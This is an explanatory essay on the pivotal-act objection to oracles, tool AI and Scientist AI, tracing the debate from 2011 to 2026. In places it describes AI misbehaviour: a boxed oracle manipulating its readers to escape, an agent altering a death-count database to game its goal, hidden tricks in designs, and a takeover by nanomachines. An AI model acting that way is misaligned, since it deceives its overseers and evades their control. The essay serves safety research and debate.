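# Can a safe oracle stop others from building dangerous AI agents? The pivotal-act objection to oracles, tool AI and Scientist AI

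## What are oracles, tool AI, Scientist AI and pivotal acts?

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe involve building systems that only answer questions. Such a system would forecast, explain and calculate, and people would decide what to do with its answers. The idea is older than today's language models. Its most developed version is Scientist AI, a programme that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal.

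The pivotal-act objection is that even a perfectly safe system of this kind would not help much. A company's harmless question-answering machine does not stop a competitor or a government from building an AI that acts on its own and does catastrophic damage. Stopping them would take a "pivotal act", and on this view any AI powerful enough to make one possible is dangerous because of that power. The objection's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its strength depends partly on how terms are defined, and people in this debate have not always defined them the same way.

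### Agents, oracles and tools

Suppose the mayor of a large city has an AI that knows far more about roads than her traffic department does. She asks it to reduce the city's traffic deaths. How it responds depends on what kind of system it is.

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in the world to reach goals. Given the mayor's request and the right passwords, an agent might retime the traffic lights, order speed cameras and chase the contractor who is late with a new crossing. It might then watch the casualty figures and change its approach if they didn't fall. People want agents because nobody has to approve each step. That also worries safety researchers, because an agent could lower the recorded number of deaths by closing every road or altering the police database that holds the count.

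An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The mayor now has to turn her request into a question, such as "Which ten junctions will have the most deaths next year?" The oracle replies, and the streets stay the same until somebody in city hall changes them. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. That exception matters because the mayor may act on an answer.

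*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which an oracle earns its highest reward by escaping confinement, and at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its release. In that model, any intelligent oracle gives such an answer, even if the box itself is perfect. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the worst case on the grounds that any design safe in that case will also be safe in easier ones. This setup also reflects how much of the early literature pictured an oracle, as a boxed agent whose only remaining action is speech.

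Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this picture overlooked the most ordinary kind of software. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces part of his 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best and has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky suggested that a very capable AI could work the same way. Such a tool AI computes and displays options or information and leaves every action to its user. The mayor's tool would score thousands of combinations of measures by the deaths each would probably prevent, then show her the top few with their costs and side effects. She could change the weights and run it again, or ignore the results.

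Karnofsky wrote the contrast between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises that calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. Because the programs differ only in this second step, Karnofsky concluded that programmers can build the tool instead of the agent wherever they can separate the two steps. Some commenters on the post concluded instead that anyone who has the tool can turn it into an agent with little extra work.

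For Karnofsky, a tool has no goals at all, whereas the oracles he had read about either had hostile goals and were tightly confined, or were carefully built with the goal of answering helpfully. That difference matters less to the pivotal-act objection than the fact that neither a tool nor an oracle affects the world, including a rival developer, until a person acts. From here on, "oracle" means any AI that only answers questions, whether or not it has goals.

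### What Scientist AI leaves out

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, but a classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities is not, although it would acquire a preference of sorts if its designers gave one class double weight in training. Bengio and colleagues claim that humans are in danger of losing control of an AI only if it has all three, so removing any one would remove most of that danger.

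They want Scientist AI to keep its intelligence, and they claim to eliminate its goal-directedness but only to reduce its affordances "greatly", since a system that outputs probabilities still has some effect when somebody reads them. By their argument one restriction would be enough, but they impose both because agency is a matter of degree and they want a margin for error.

The mayor's case shows why we shouldn't rely on limiting affordances alone. If her traffic agent loses access to the lights, the cameras and the email, it still has its goal and one way to pursue it, which is what it tells the mayor. This is the boxed oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke. If the agent's goal is removed instead, a slanted answer no longer serves any purpose.

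Scientist AI has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and weights each theory by how well it fits and how simple it is. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. It takes a question with its context, $X$, and a candidate answer, $Y$, and outputs the probability of $Y$, averaging over the theories $T$ according to their weight given the data $D$:

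$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose the world model holds only two theories of what causes the city's traffic deaths, speed and drink-driving. The speed theory has a weight of 0.6 and implies a 90% chance that a lower speed limit will cut deaths by a fifth. The drink-driving theory has a weight of 0.4 and implies a 20% chance. The mayor gets the weighted sum, 0.62, with no recommendation or plan. In practice nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

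The latest account of the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), calls the core of the system the Predictor. "Disinterested" means that its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper relies heavily on the distinction between predicting agents and being one. For example, the Predictor might forecast that a construction firm will lie to the mayor about accident rates, but the forecast would not itself be a lie.

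The proposal's designers acknowledge its limits. The stage that must distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true" in raw text has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. Their safety argument also covers only harm from goals inside the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, and Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody could make the Predictor part of an agent. The mayor's staff could do it by repeatedly asking what an agent bent on cutting deaths would do next, doing that, and reporting the result. A predictor that is "safe" in this sense has no dangerous goals of its own, but its owner or the company across the street may still have some.

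### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky set out the idea of a pivotal act in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki where he explained concepts from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* now defines the term as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This is meant to be a high standard. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not meet it, because either would leave the risk from AI much the same.

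The same page uses a card game to make the standard a little more exact. A dealer turns over cards until an ace appears. The aces stand for superintelligences, with red ones good for humanity and black ones fatal. The other cards are ordinary AI products, and the dealing continues however many of them appear. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable without being pivotal. The line between those two cases is a matter of judgement.

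Yudkowsky also "guarded" the definition. Arbital's *Guarded definition* describes this practice as reserving a term for a narrow meaning when one expects pressure to stretch it, and treating any stretching as an unusually strong discourtesy. Here the pressure would come from people defending their own projects. Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants, and an applicant proposes a paper on robotic vehicles and unemployment among truckers, which is much easier to write than one on controlling a superintelligence. The applicant can argue that unemployment might slow growth, which might make countries more hostile, which might feed an AI arms race. Each link is possible, but truckers' jobs are one small input among very many, and Yudkowsky wanted a term for acts that change the outcome more directly.

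Another of his examples is an oracle boxed so tightly that it can only output proofs of theorems its owners picked beforehand. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the owners learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as safe as an oracle could be, but there is no obvious way to save the world with that information. Plenty of other things advance mathematics, so the device would not be pivotal just because it did so too, even if mathematics helps alignment research. According to Arbital, MIRI would change its mind if somebody thought of a sufficiently clever use. The same page lists AIs that are absolutely safe but useless for any pivotal act, including Google Maps, which Karnofsky had held up as a model.

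The drawback of this guard is that it draws attention away from the chance that many modest improvements could together be enough, which is roughly the idea behind AI researcher Andrew Critch's alternative, the "pivotal process".

Older texts may use "pivotal" in a broader sense. Until November 2021, Arbital used the word for disasters as well as rescues, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This made it hard to ask questions such as "What is the easiest pivotal act?", because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. An editor rewrote the page that November with Yudkowsky's agreement. Arbital now calls the disasters "existential catastrophes" and uses "astronomically significant events" for disasters and rescues together.

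Even the revised definition is broader than common usage. It includes, for example, making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive, which would not by itself stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In arguments about oracles, people usually mean an act that does stop someone. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes a pivotal act as one "that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and an unaligned AGI has goals that conflict with ours. From here on, "pivotal act" has this narrower sense. A "pivotal weak act" would be a pivotal act that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky denies that any exist.

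The narrow sense can also include acts that the broad one would exclude. For example, halting every rival for three years would make little difference a billion years later unless somebody used that time to make AI safe or arrange a longer halt.

The rivals are real companies that are building agents. Shivam's *AI in 2026*, a review of the year for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta all expanded their work on AI that carries out tasks for users. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes two of these agents: OpenAI's "dots", always-on assistants that can work across several of a user's computers, and Meta's Muse, which takes instructions through a smartwatch and books event tickets.

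## How does the objection run, and where did it come from?

The worry about rivals is older than any of these products, but it took about ten years to become the centre of the objection. The people who first argued about oracles and tools mostly asked whether such a system would be safe and useful, and they mentioned other developers only in occasional emails and paragraphs.

### The seventh team

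An early exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), began with a phone call and continued over six weeks of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, valued the Singularity Institute's work on "Friendly AI", an agent whose goals fit with human ones. Karnofsky doubted that the work would matter because he expected the first very capable AI to be a tool, a sort of Google Maps for everything.

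Tallinn asked what would happen if several groups each had such a system. He thought each group would be under enormous pressure to improve its system's predictions, cut the time the system spent waiting for a human, and sabotage the other groups. Karnofsky agreed, especially about the sabotage, but he didn't expect the contest to last. He thought whoever switched on the first system could use it to design superweapons, take control of the world and stop anyone else from developing AI, and that a lead of a day might be enough. So Karnofsky, who was defending tools in 2011, already believed that a tool could stop rivals. He was afraid of what its owner might do, but thought the system would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

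Tallinn also asked whether teams of people with narrower AI tools could become powerful enough to delay or block fully general AI, perhaps by making a world government possible. This is close to the modern question. He thought it was a real possibility, but put the probability "significantly below 50%".

Karnofsky (2012) wrote even less about rivals in his public critique of May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He mainly compared a tool with a Friendly agent. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute launched an agent it believed to be Friendly, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought a tool was much safer and could help people design and test a safe agent later.

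Karnofsky discusses competitors in only one short passage. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He answered that anyone that reckless would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either. He thought the right protection was "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". He didn't say what those measures would be or who would enforce them, and most of the later argument is about those two questions.

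Yudkowsky's reply the same year is almost entirely about safety and expertise. He argued that a tool clever enough to be useful would work internally much like an agent. It would need a model of the world, some grasp of what its user wanted, and a way to choose among more plans than it could examine. So building it safely would take the same specialists as building a safe agent. He compared doubting this to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company couldn't do it for a banana company.

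He also discussed a reader's example of how a tool could go wrong without hostile intent. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky claimed that nearly all software works as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that a computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Engineers leave humans out of a decision when consulting them is more trouble than it is worth. Yudkowsky used this to explain why tool AI hadn't seemed the obvious solution to other researchers. It is also a reason to expect that someone will build agents, though he didn't emphasize this at the time. A developer whose product acts without approval has an advantage over one whose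 product always needs it.

That July, the institute's executive director made the point about rivals openly in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He wrote that people have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful, and that even if the first six teams are careful and build only tools, the seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had never claimed that building tools would be enough. The point about the seventh team is one sentence in a very long post, but that sentence already contains about half of the later objection.

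Muehlhauser's answer to the seventh team was Friendly AI. He argued that a superintelligence with humane goals could prevent every other existential catastrophe, possibly for billions of years. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gave a layman's version of the same position. The commenter argued that people will keep building AIs of every type, and that there is some chance one of them will be both hostile and immensely powerful. In the commenter's view, the only way to prevent this is a Friendly AI that expands until no other AI can challenge it, known in the field as a "singleton". Another commenter compared Karnofsky's advice to asking the physicists of the 1930s to work on something similar to an atomic bomb but less destructive.

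Karnofsky's 90% makes more sense given that the alternative to a tool was a machine permanently in charge of the world, whose designers would get no second attempt if they had made a mistake.

### From a permanent ruler to a single act

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared these designs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the tenth chapter, lists his four "castes" of AI: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next. A sovereign, such as the Friendly singleton, has an open-ended mandate to act in the world.

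Oracles do fairly well in Bostrom's comparison. According to *From Superinelligence*, an unsigned set of notes on the chapter, he thought that every boxing method could be applied to them and that their owners could compare the answers of several oracles. But he also saw an oracle as a source of great power. It might give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and it offers little protection if the operator is foolish. Bostrom worried more than Karnofsky about tools, because a search powerful enough to find solutions that people have missed may also find harmful ones, or begin to plan as an agent would.

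This is still mostly about which design is safest to build. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, is likewise mainly about how dangerous an oracle is and whether boxing helps. But Bostrom's chapter does make clearer that if an oracle can decide a contest between developers, it does so through its operator. Any account of how an oracle would stop a rival therefore has to include what the operator does with the oracle's answers.

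In the following years, Yudkowsky worked on limited AI that could do one job and then stop, which is less demanding than governing well forever. The central question, according to Arbital, is which pivotal act could be performed by an AI that is much safer to build because it is built only for that act.

The page's card game already included rivals, and ordinary AI products never stop the dealing in it. An oracle that only its owner consults would be another ordinary product, so it would not stop the dealing either.

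By 2022, rival developers had become central to the objection. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster, and several of the first ten concern other developers. Yudkowsky argued there that nobody can just decide not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, even if every powerful developer held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

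His example of a rival was Facebook's AI research laboratory, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining talk of safety. A developer can make an AI safe by making it weak, he wrote, but a weak AI, like a sponge, wouldn't stop Facebook from building a dangerous one six months later. He concluded that while only a few groups have AGI, at least one of them must use it for a pivotal act. He compared an AI strong enough for this to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the features that keep it from melting down.

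MIRI hosts an edited version of the essay that mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use". The newer phrase puts slightly more emphasis on the people using the AI, but the reasoning is unchanged.

### The argument in five premises

The version of the objection below combines these texts. It uses "passive system" to mean any oracle, tool AI or predictor that leaves action to people.

1. Several parties can build dangerous agents, or soon will be able to.
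2. One such agent can be catastrophic for everyone.
3. A passive system does not stop those parties.
4. Stopping them takes a pivotal act.
5. Any system that can supply a pivotal act is dangerous.

Therefore, a safe passive system leaves the main risk in place.

Premise 2 makes other people's choices matter. If the mayor buys an oracle for her traffic department and the next city buys an agent that closes every road there, her own streets are no more dangerous than before. The objection concerns agents whose failures would harm people elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, pays an unsuspecting person to mix the resulting proteins, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everybody at once. The premise requires only that some failure of some agent could reach people who had no part in building it, so one can accept it without finding that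 story likely.

The first three premises alone support only the modest conclusion that making one's own AI safe is not enough. Probably no one in the 2012 exchange denied this.

Karnofsky himself wanted security measures against reckless programmers as well as tools. The modest conclusion is a reason to add something else, such as laws, inspections or treaties, to building the oracle. It doesn't imply that the oracle is a waste of money.

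The dilemma arises only with premises 4 and 5. If stopping rivals takes a pivotal act, and any system that can supply one is dangerous, then the owner of a passive system has two bad options. She can keep it weak enough to be safe, but then it can't stop anyone, or she can make it strong enough to stop everyone and have to control a dangerous AI, the problem she chose an oracle to avoid.

The argument leaves a step unstated between those two premises. A pivotal act might not need an AI, since governments could in principle shut down every dangerous project themselves. Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't work because the rivals are about as capable as the people trying to stop them and don't want to be stopped. If people could do it unaided, he argues, they could do it now, and they can't. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a government may have the power to restrain developers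 but not yet be willing to use it, and its willingness could change without any AI performing a superhuman feat.

"Dangerous" in premise 5 also has two meanings. Yudkowsky mainly means that the AI itself would escape control. Karnofsky in 2011, and Bostrom in his remarks on operators, were thinking of an owner who misuses a system that works perfectly. A predictor with no goals of its own might remove the first danger without changing the second.

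### Five developers and one oracle

A small calculation gives a sense of how much one developer's restraint is worth. Suppose that five developers are building agents and that each has an independent 10% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Each then has a 90% chance of getting through the year without one. The chance that at least one of the five fails is:

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

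Now one developer switches to a perfectly safe oracle, and the other four carry on:

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

The yearly risk falls from 41% to 34%. Those seven points are the chance that the developer who switched would have been the only one to cause a catastrophe. That is a large benefit by most standards, but about five-sixths of the risk remains. Over five years, the risk falls from 93% to 88%.

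The 10% is invented, and the result depends on several other assumptions. The five risks are equal, independent and constant from year to year. Nobody enters or leaves the race. The oracle carries no risk at all, even though, as Tallinn warned in 2011, a trivial "master program" could turn one into an agent. And the switch has no effect on what the other four do. Changing some of these assumptions makes a big difference:

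| Assumption | Yearly risk with five agents | Yearly risk after one developer switches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent risks of 10% | 41% | 34% |
| The developer who switches was the most careful (2%, the others 12%) | 41% | 40% |
| The developer who switches was the most reckless (30%, the others 5%) | 43% | 19% |
| All the agents share one flaw and fail together or not at all | 10% | 10% |
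| The other four respond by taking more risk (12% each) | 41% | 40% |
| The other four adopt safety measures from the one who switched (5% each) | 41% | 19% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because a developer willing to give up agents for safety's sake was probably one of the careful ones. The last two rows matter most for the rest of the debate, because the effect on rivals can easily outweigh the risk that the developer removed by switching. If the other four raise their risk from 10% to a little over 12%, perhaps because they gained the customers who wanted agents, the benefit disappears. If they copy something that halves their risk, the benefit roughly triples.

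The same numbers also show how strong premise 5 has to be. A pivotal act that permanently ended the danger from the other four but had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe itself would still be less risky than leaving those four alone for two years, which carries a 57% risk. So the objection needs more than the claim that an AI capable of a pivotal act would be somewhat dangerous. Yudkowsky says he would accept a pivotal AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he claims that nobody is on course to achieve even that with present techniques, and that such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% could accept all five premises and still favour the act.

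### Where the replies disagree

Few of the replies dispute premise 1, that several parties can build dangerous agents. One could argue against it that the owner of a safe system could stay so far ahead that nobody else would build a dangerous agent in time. People who reject premise 2 think that no single agent could do so much harm, but then there is less reason to want a safe oracle. Bengio proposed Scientist AI because he accepts the danger.

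Those who hope that trusted AI forecasts could move governments are denying premise 3, that a passive system does not stop rivals. A forecast wouldn't restrain anyone by itself, but officials who believed it might. Bengio's guardrail estimates the harm of an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold. It would also count against premise 3 if rivals installed it (last row of the table).

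Critch disputes premise 4 with his idea of a pivotal process. He thinks many people and institutions could reach the same outcome together, without one decisive act by one developer. Karnofsky's security measures from 2012 also count against premise 4, if ordinary law and policing could deliver them.

The case for a predictor without goals disputes premise 5. If a powerful AI is dangerous because of its goals, a system without goals might supply the knowledge for a pivotal act without being dangerous in Yudkowsky's sense. Anyone who believes in a pivotal weak act also rejects this premise, but because they think the AI could be too weak to do harm.

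Karnofsky has since described another route, which doesn't involve oracles. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that a safety-minded company can stay in the race and make its precautions cheap enough for competitors to adopt. He put the odds of things going well at about 50%, even if developers remain reckless, which makes him far more hopeful than Yudkowsky. But he also rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, rivals are less likely to follow one company's example of restraint, because they weren't waiting for somebody else to stop first.

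## Which tasks would stop rival developers, and could a predictor supply them?

The claim that every system capable of a pivotal act is dangerous is hard to judge without examples. People who write about this often discuss the same few: destroying the world's AI chips, designing advanced nanotechnology, running copies of human minds at high speed, proving theorems, and solving alignment before anyone builds something lethal. A predictor could contribute to each of them, usually by supplying a probability or a design, but this would not affect rivals until somebody used it.

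### Destroying the world's AI chips

In September 2021, Yudkowsky had a written debate about how hard alignment is with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was. Yudkowsky expected that the first groups with AGI would have, at best, between three months and two years to carry out a pivotal act. He gave his usual example, in which one group builds self-replicating machines of molecular size and releases them into the open air to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run large AI systems.

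He immediately said that he didn't plan to do this. The machines would have to find chips throughout a complicated world without damaging anything else, which would make the AI behind them needlessly difficult to align. He had an easier act in mind but didn't name it, because it was just as far outside what people will discuss in politics. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, he calls burning the GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required. Showing that burning them is a terrible plan therefore doesn't refute him, but nobody can check how mild the overestimate is without knowing the easier act.

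The owner of a predictor might ask, "If we build this device and release it, how likely is it to disable nearly all AI chips within a month and harm nothing else?" The predictor would return a probability, say 3%. Somebody would still have to think of the device, build it, release it, and deal with the governments whose property it had destroyed. They would also have to keep the chip factories closed, because a company that still has its engineers can order new chips. If all this worked, rivals would stop, at least until they could replace their hardware.

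In the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon objects to calling something a pivotal act if it merely delays AGI by a few years or decades, although such a delay fits the narrower sense of the term.

### Designing nanotechnology

Arbital lists nanotechnology as a potential pivotal act only if it gives the AI's operators a direct route to another pivotal act, such as preventing hostile superintelligences. Molecular machines alone don't stop rival developers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if humanity survives at all, he hopes it will be by using an AI only to engineer such machines. He considered this lethally dangerous, but less so than having an AI write AI code or model human psychology in great detail.

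It isn't obvious how a predictor could design anything, since it only assigns probabilities to statements. Proteins, which are natural machines of roughly the right size, show the difficulty. A protein with 100 links, each of which can be any of 20 amino acids, has $20^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{130}$. The owner can't ask about every one. But she can ask for the design one link at a time. She assumes that the finished protein does its job, and asks how probable each of the 20 amino acids is as the first link. She picks a likely one, adds it to her assumptions and moves on to the second link:

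$$P(x_1, \dots, x_{100} \mid \text{it works}) = \prod_{i=1}^{100} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, \text{it works})$$

This takes 100 × 20 = 2,000 questions, so a good enough predictor could supply designs as well as verdicts. But answering those questions well is about as hard as finding a protein that works, so the difficult search still has to happen inside the predictor. Whether a design found this way could be dangerous, even if the predictor has no goals, is a separate dispute.

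Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about how far one can restrict an AI and still get something useful from it. Its sceptic, Bob, says that anyone who asks an AI how to build an intelligent nanotechnological system might as well stop pretending that the AI is an oracle. That seems too strong, because people would still have to build the system themselves and could have others examine the design first. But building it would take a laboratory, money and time, and rivals could continue their own development until it worked.

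### Running researchers at high speed

In another of Arbital's examples, an AI uses nanotechnology to build a device that scans human brains and runs the copies on a computer. It copies fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each could do 27 years of thinking in a day. If a rival were six months away from AGI, the copies would experience those six months as 5,000 years.

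Arbital counts this as pivotal because fifty unhurried researchers could do centuries of work on alignment, although they might still fail. It isn't yet pivotal in the narrower sense of stopping others, because rivals keep working and the researchers still have to find a way to stop them or protect everyone else from what they build.

The AI in this story does the building itself, and works out how to do it without simulating a whole brain as a test. A predictor would only estimate how likely a given scanner is to produce a faithful copy, and engineers would have to do the rest. Computing power is also a problem, because running fifty brains at 10,000 times normal speed takes as much of it as running 500,000 at normal speed. If one developer can get that much, its rivals can probably get enough for a dangerous AI.

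### The theorem oracle

In Arbital's dialogue, Alice, who likes oracles, restricts her design step by step until the AI can only prove theorems its owners chose beforehand, using the axioms of standard set theory. She first puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob objects that it could manipulate whoever reads its answers, so she limits the answers to a few bits and proposes to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could pick whichever policy favours a hostile AI later on. Alice finally settles for proofs that go straight to a checking machine, which outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it.

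Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless. He says that if MIRI had owned such a box all along, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be "maybe a week or a month ahead". Its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is coming up with theorems. An oracle that suggested theorems would help more, but Bob would worry that it might hide a trick in the design of a future AI.

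A reader's comment on the page suggests a way around the one-bit limit. Suppose the owners want a 1,000-bit design that meets some mathematical specification. They ask whether such a design exists, then whether one exists that starts with 1. If so, they next ask whether one starts with 11, and if not, whether one starts with 01. After about 1,000 questions they have the whole design, much as the protein's designer got hers.

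The oracle is therefore useless because it needs a mathematical specification of the task, not because it gives one-bit answers. A programmer can define a faster sorting program mathematically, but nobody knows how to do that for "a device that keeps five companies and two governments from building dangerous AI". The comment also says that an oracle that sometimes declines to answer could still cause trouble, presumably by choosing which answers to withhold.

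Yudkowsky was more open to theorem-provers than Bob is. Ngo asked whether his view of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. He said that if some pivotal act needed only proofs, research on it would "immediately trump everything else", though he didn't know how to build even that AI safely. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A fairly shallow system, trained on huge numbers of proofs, might produce one. In reality, nobody has found a theorem whose proof would save the world.

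### The mathematics results of 2026

Something like the AI that Ngo asked about now exists. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results and include solutions to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so it published about one family for every eleven. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

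The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. Despite the word "agent", this is close to how an oracle works, though it doesn't show whether the model has goals.

About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People may have done some of the formalising. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for ten earlier results.

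OpenAI withdrew three papers from the collection within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected the other two, and counts 14 other manuscripts that OpenAI revised. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

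Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anybody at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can think up some of the ideas, which Bob considered the main work, and "a week or a month" is probably too pessimistic. But Bob was also afraid of an oracle that chooses its own theorems.

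Formal checking has its own weakness, because the computer may check a different claim from the one people read. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. A mismatch like this would be far more worrying in a proof that an AI system is safe, because people would be relying on a claim the computer hadn't checked.

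Rivals carried on. Days before OpenAI's release, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Meta had used an ordinary chat window. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions advances by Anthropic and Google. OpenAI wasn't trying to restrain anyone with its theorems, so this is only weak evidence about what an owner determined to stop its rivals could do. Still, Alice hoped for an oracle that would push mathematics far ahead. One company now has something similar, and nobody has found a way to stop a competitor with it.

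### Solving alignment faster than people can

Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, in which an AI would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be even harder to do safely than nanotechnology, because it involves writing AI code and understanding human psychology. He replied that anyone able to control such an AI would do better to start with an act that required less control.

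A solution to alignment doesn't stop anyone either. It would give its owner instructions for building a safe agent. Rivals might follow them if doing so took little money or effort, or the owner might build the safe agent and use it for a second act that did stop them. A predictor could help by answering questions like "If we train this model by this method, how often will it lie to its users?" It would return a rate, and people would have to do the training.

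AI systems already do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a set of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, caving to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scored it. The agents shared their results and built on each other's methods.

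Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, so they didn't eliminate any of the failures.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

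The choice of failures is a bigger limitation for the pivotal-act debate. All ten have public benchmarks, so a program can check whether a method works. The study leaves out problems where human judgement is unreliable and an automated researcher's mistakes could pass unnoticed, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors. These problems are much closer to what Yudkowsky means by alignment.

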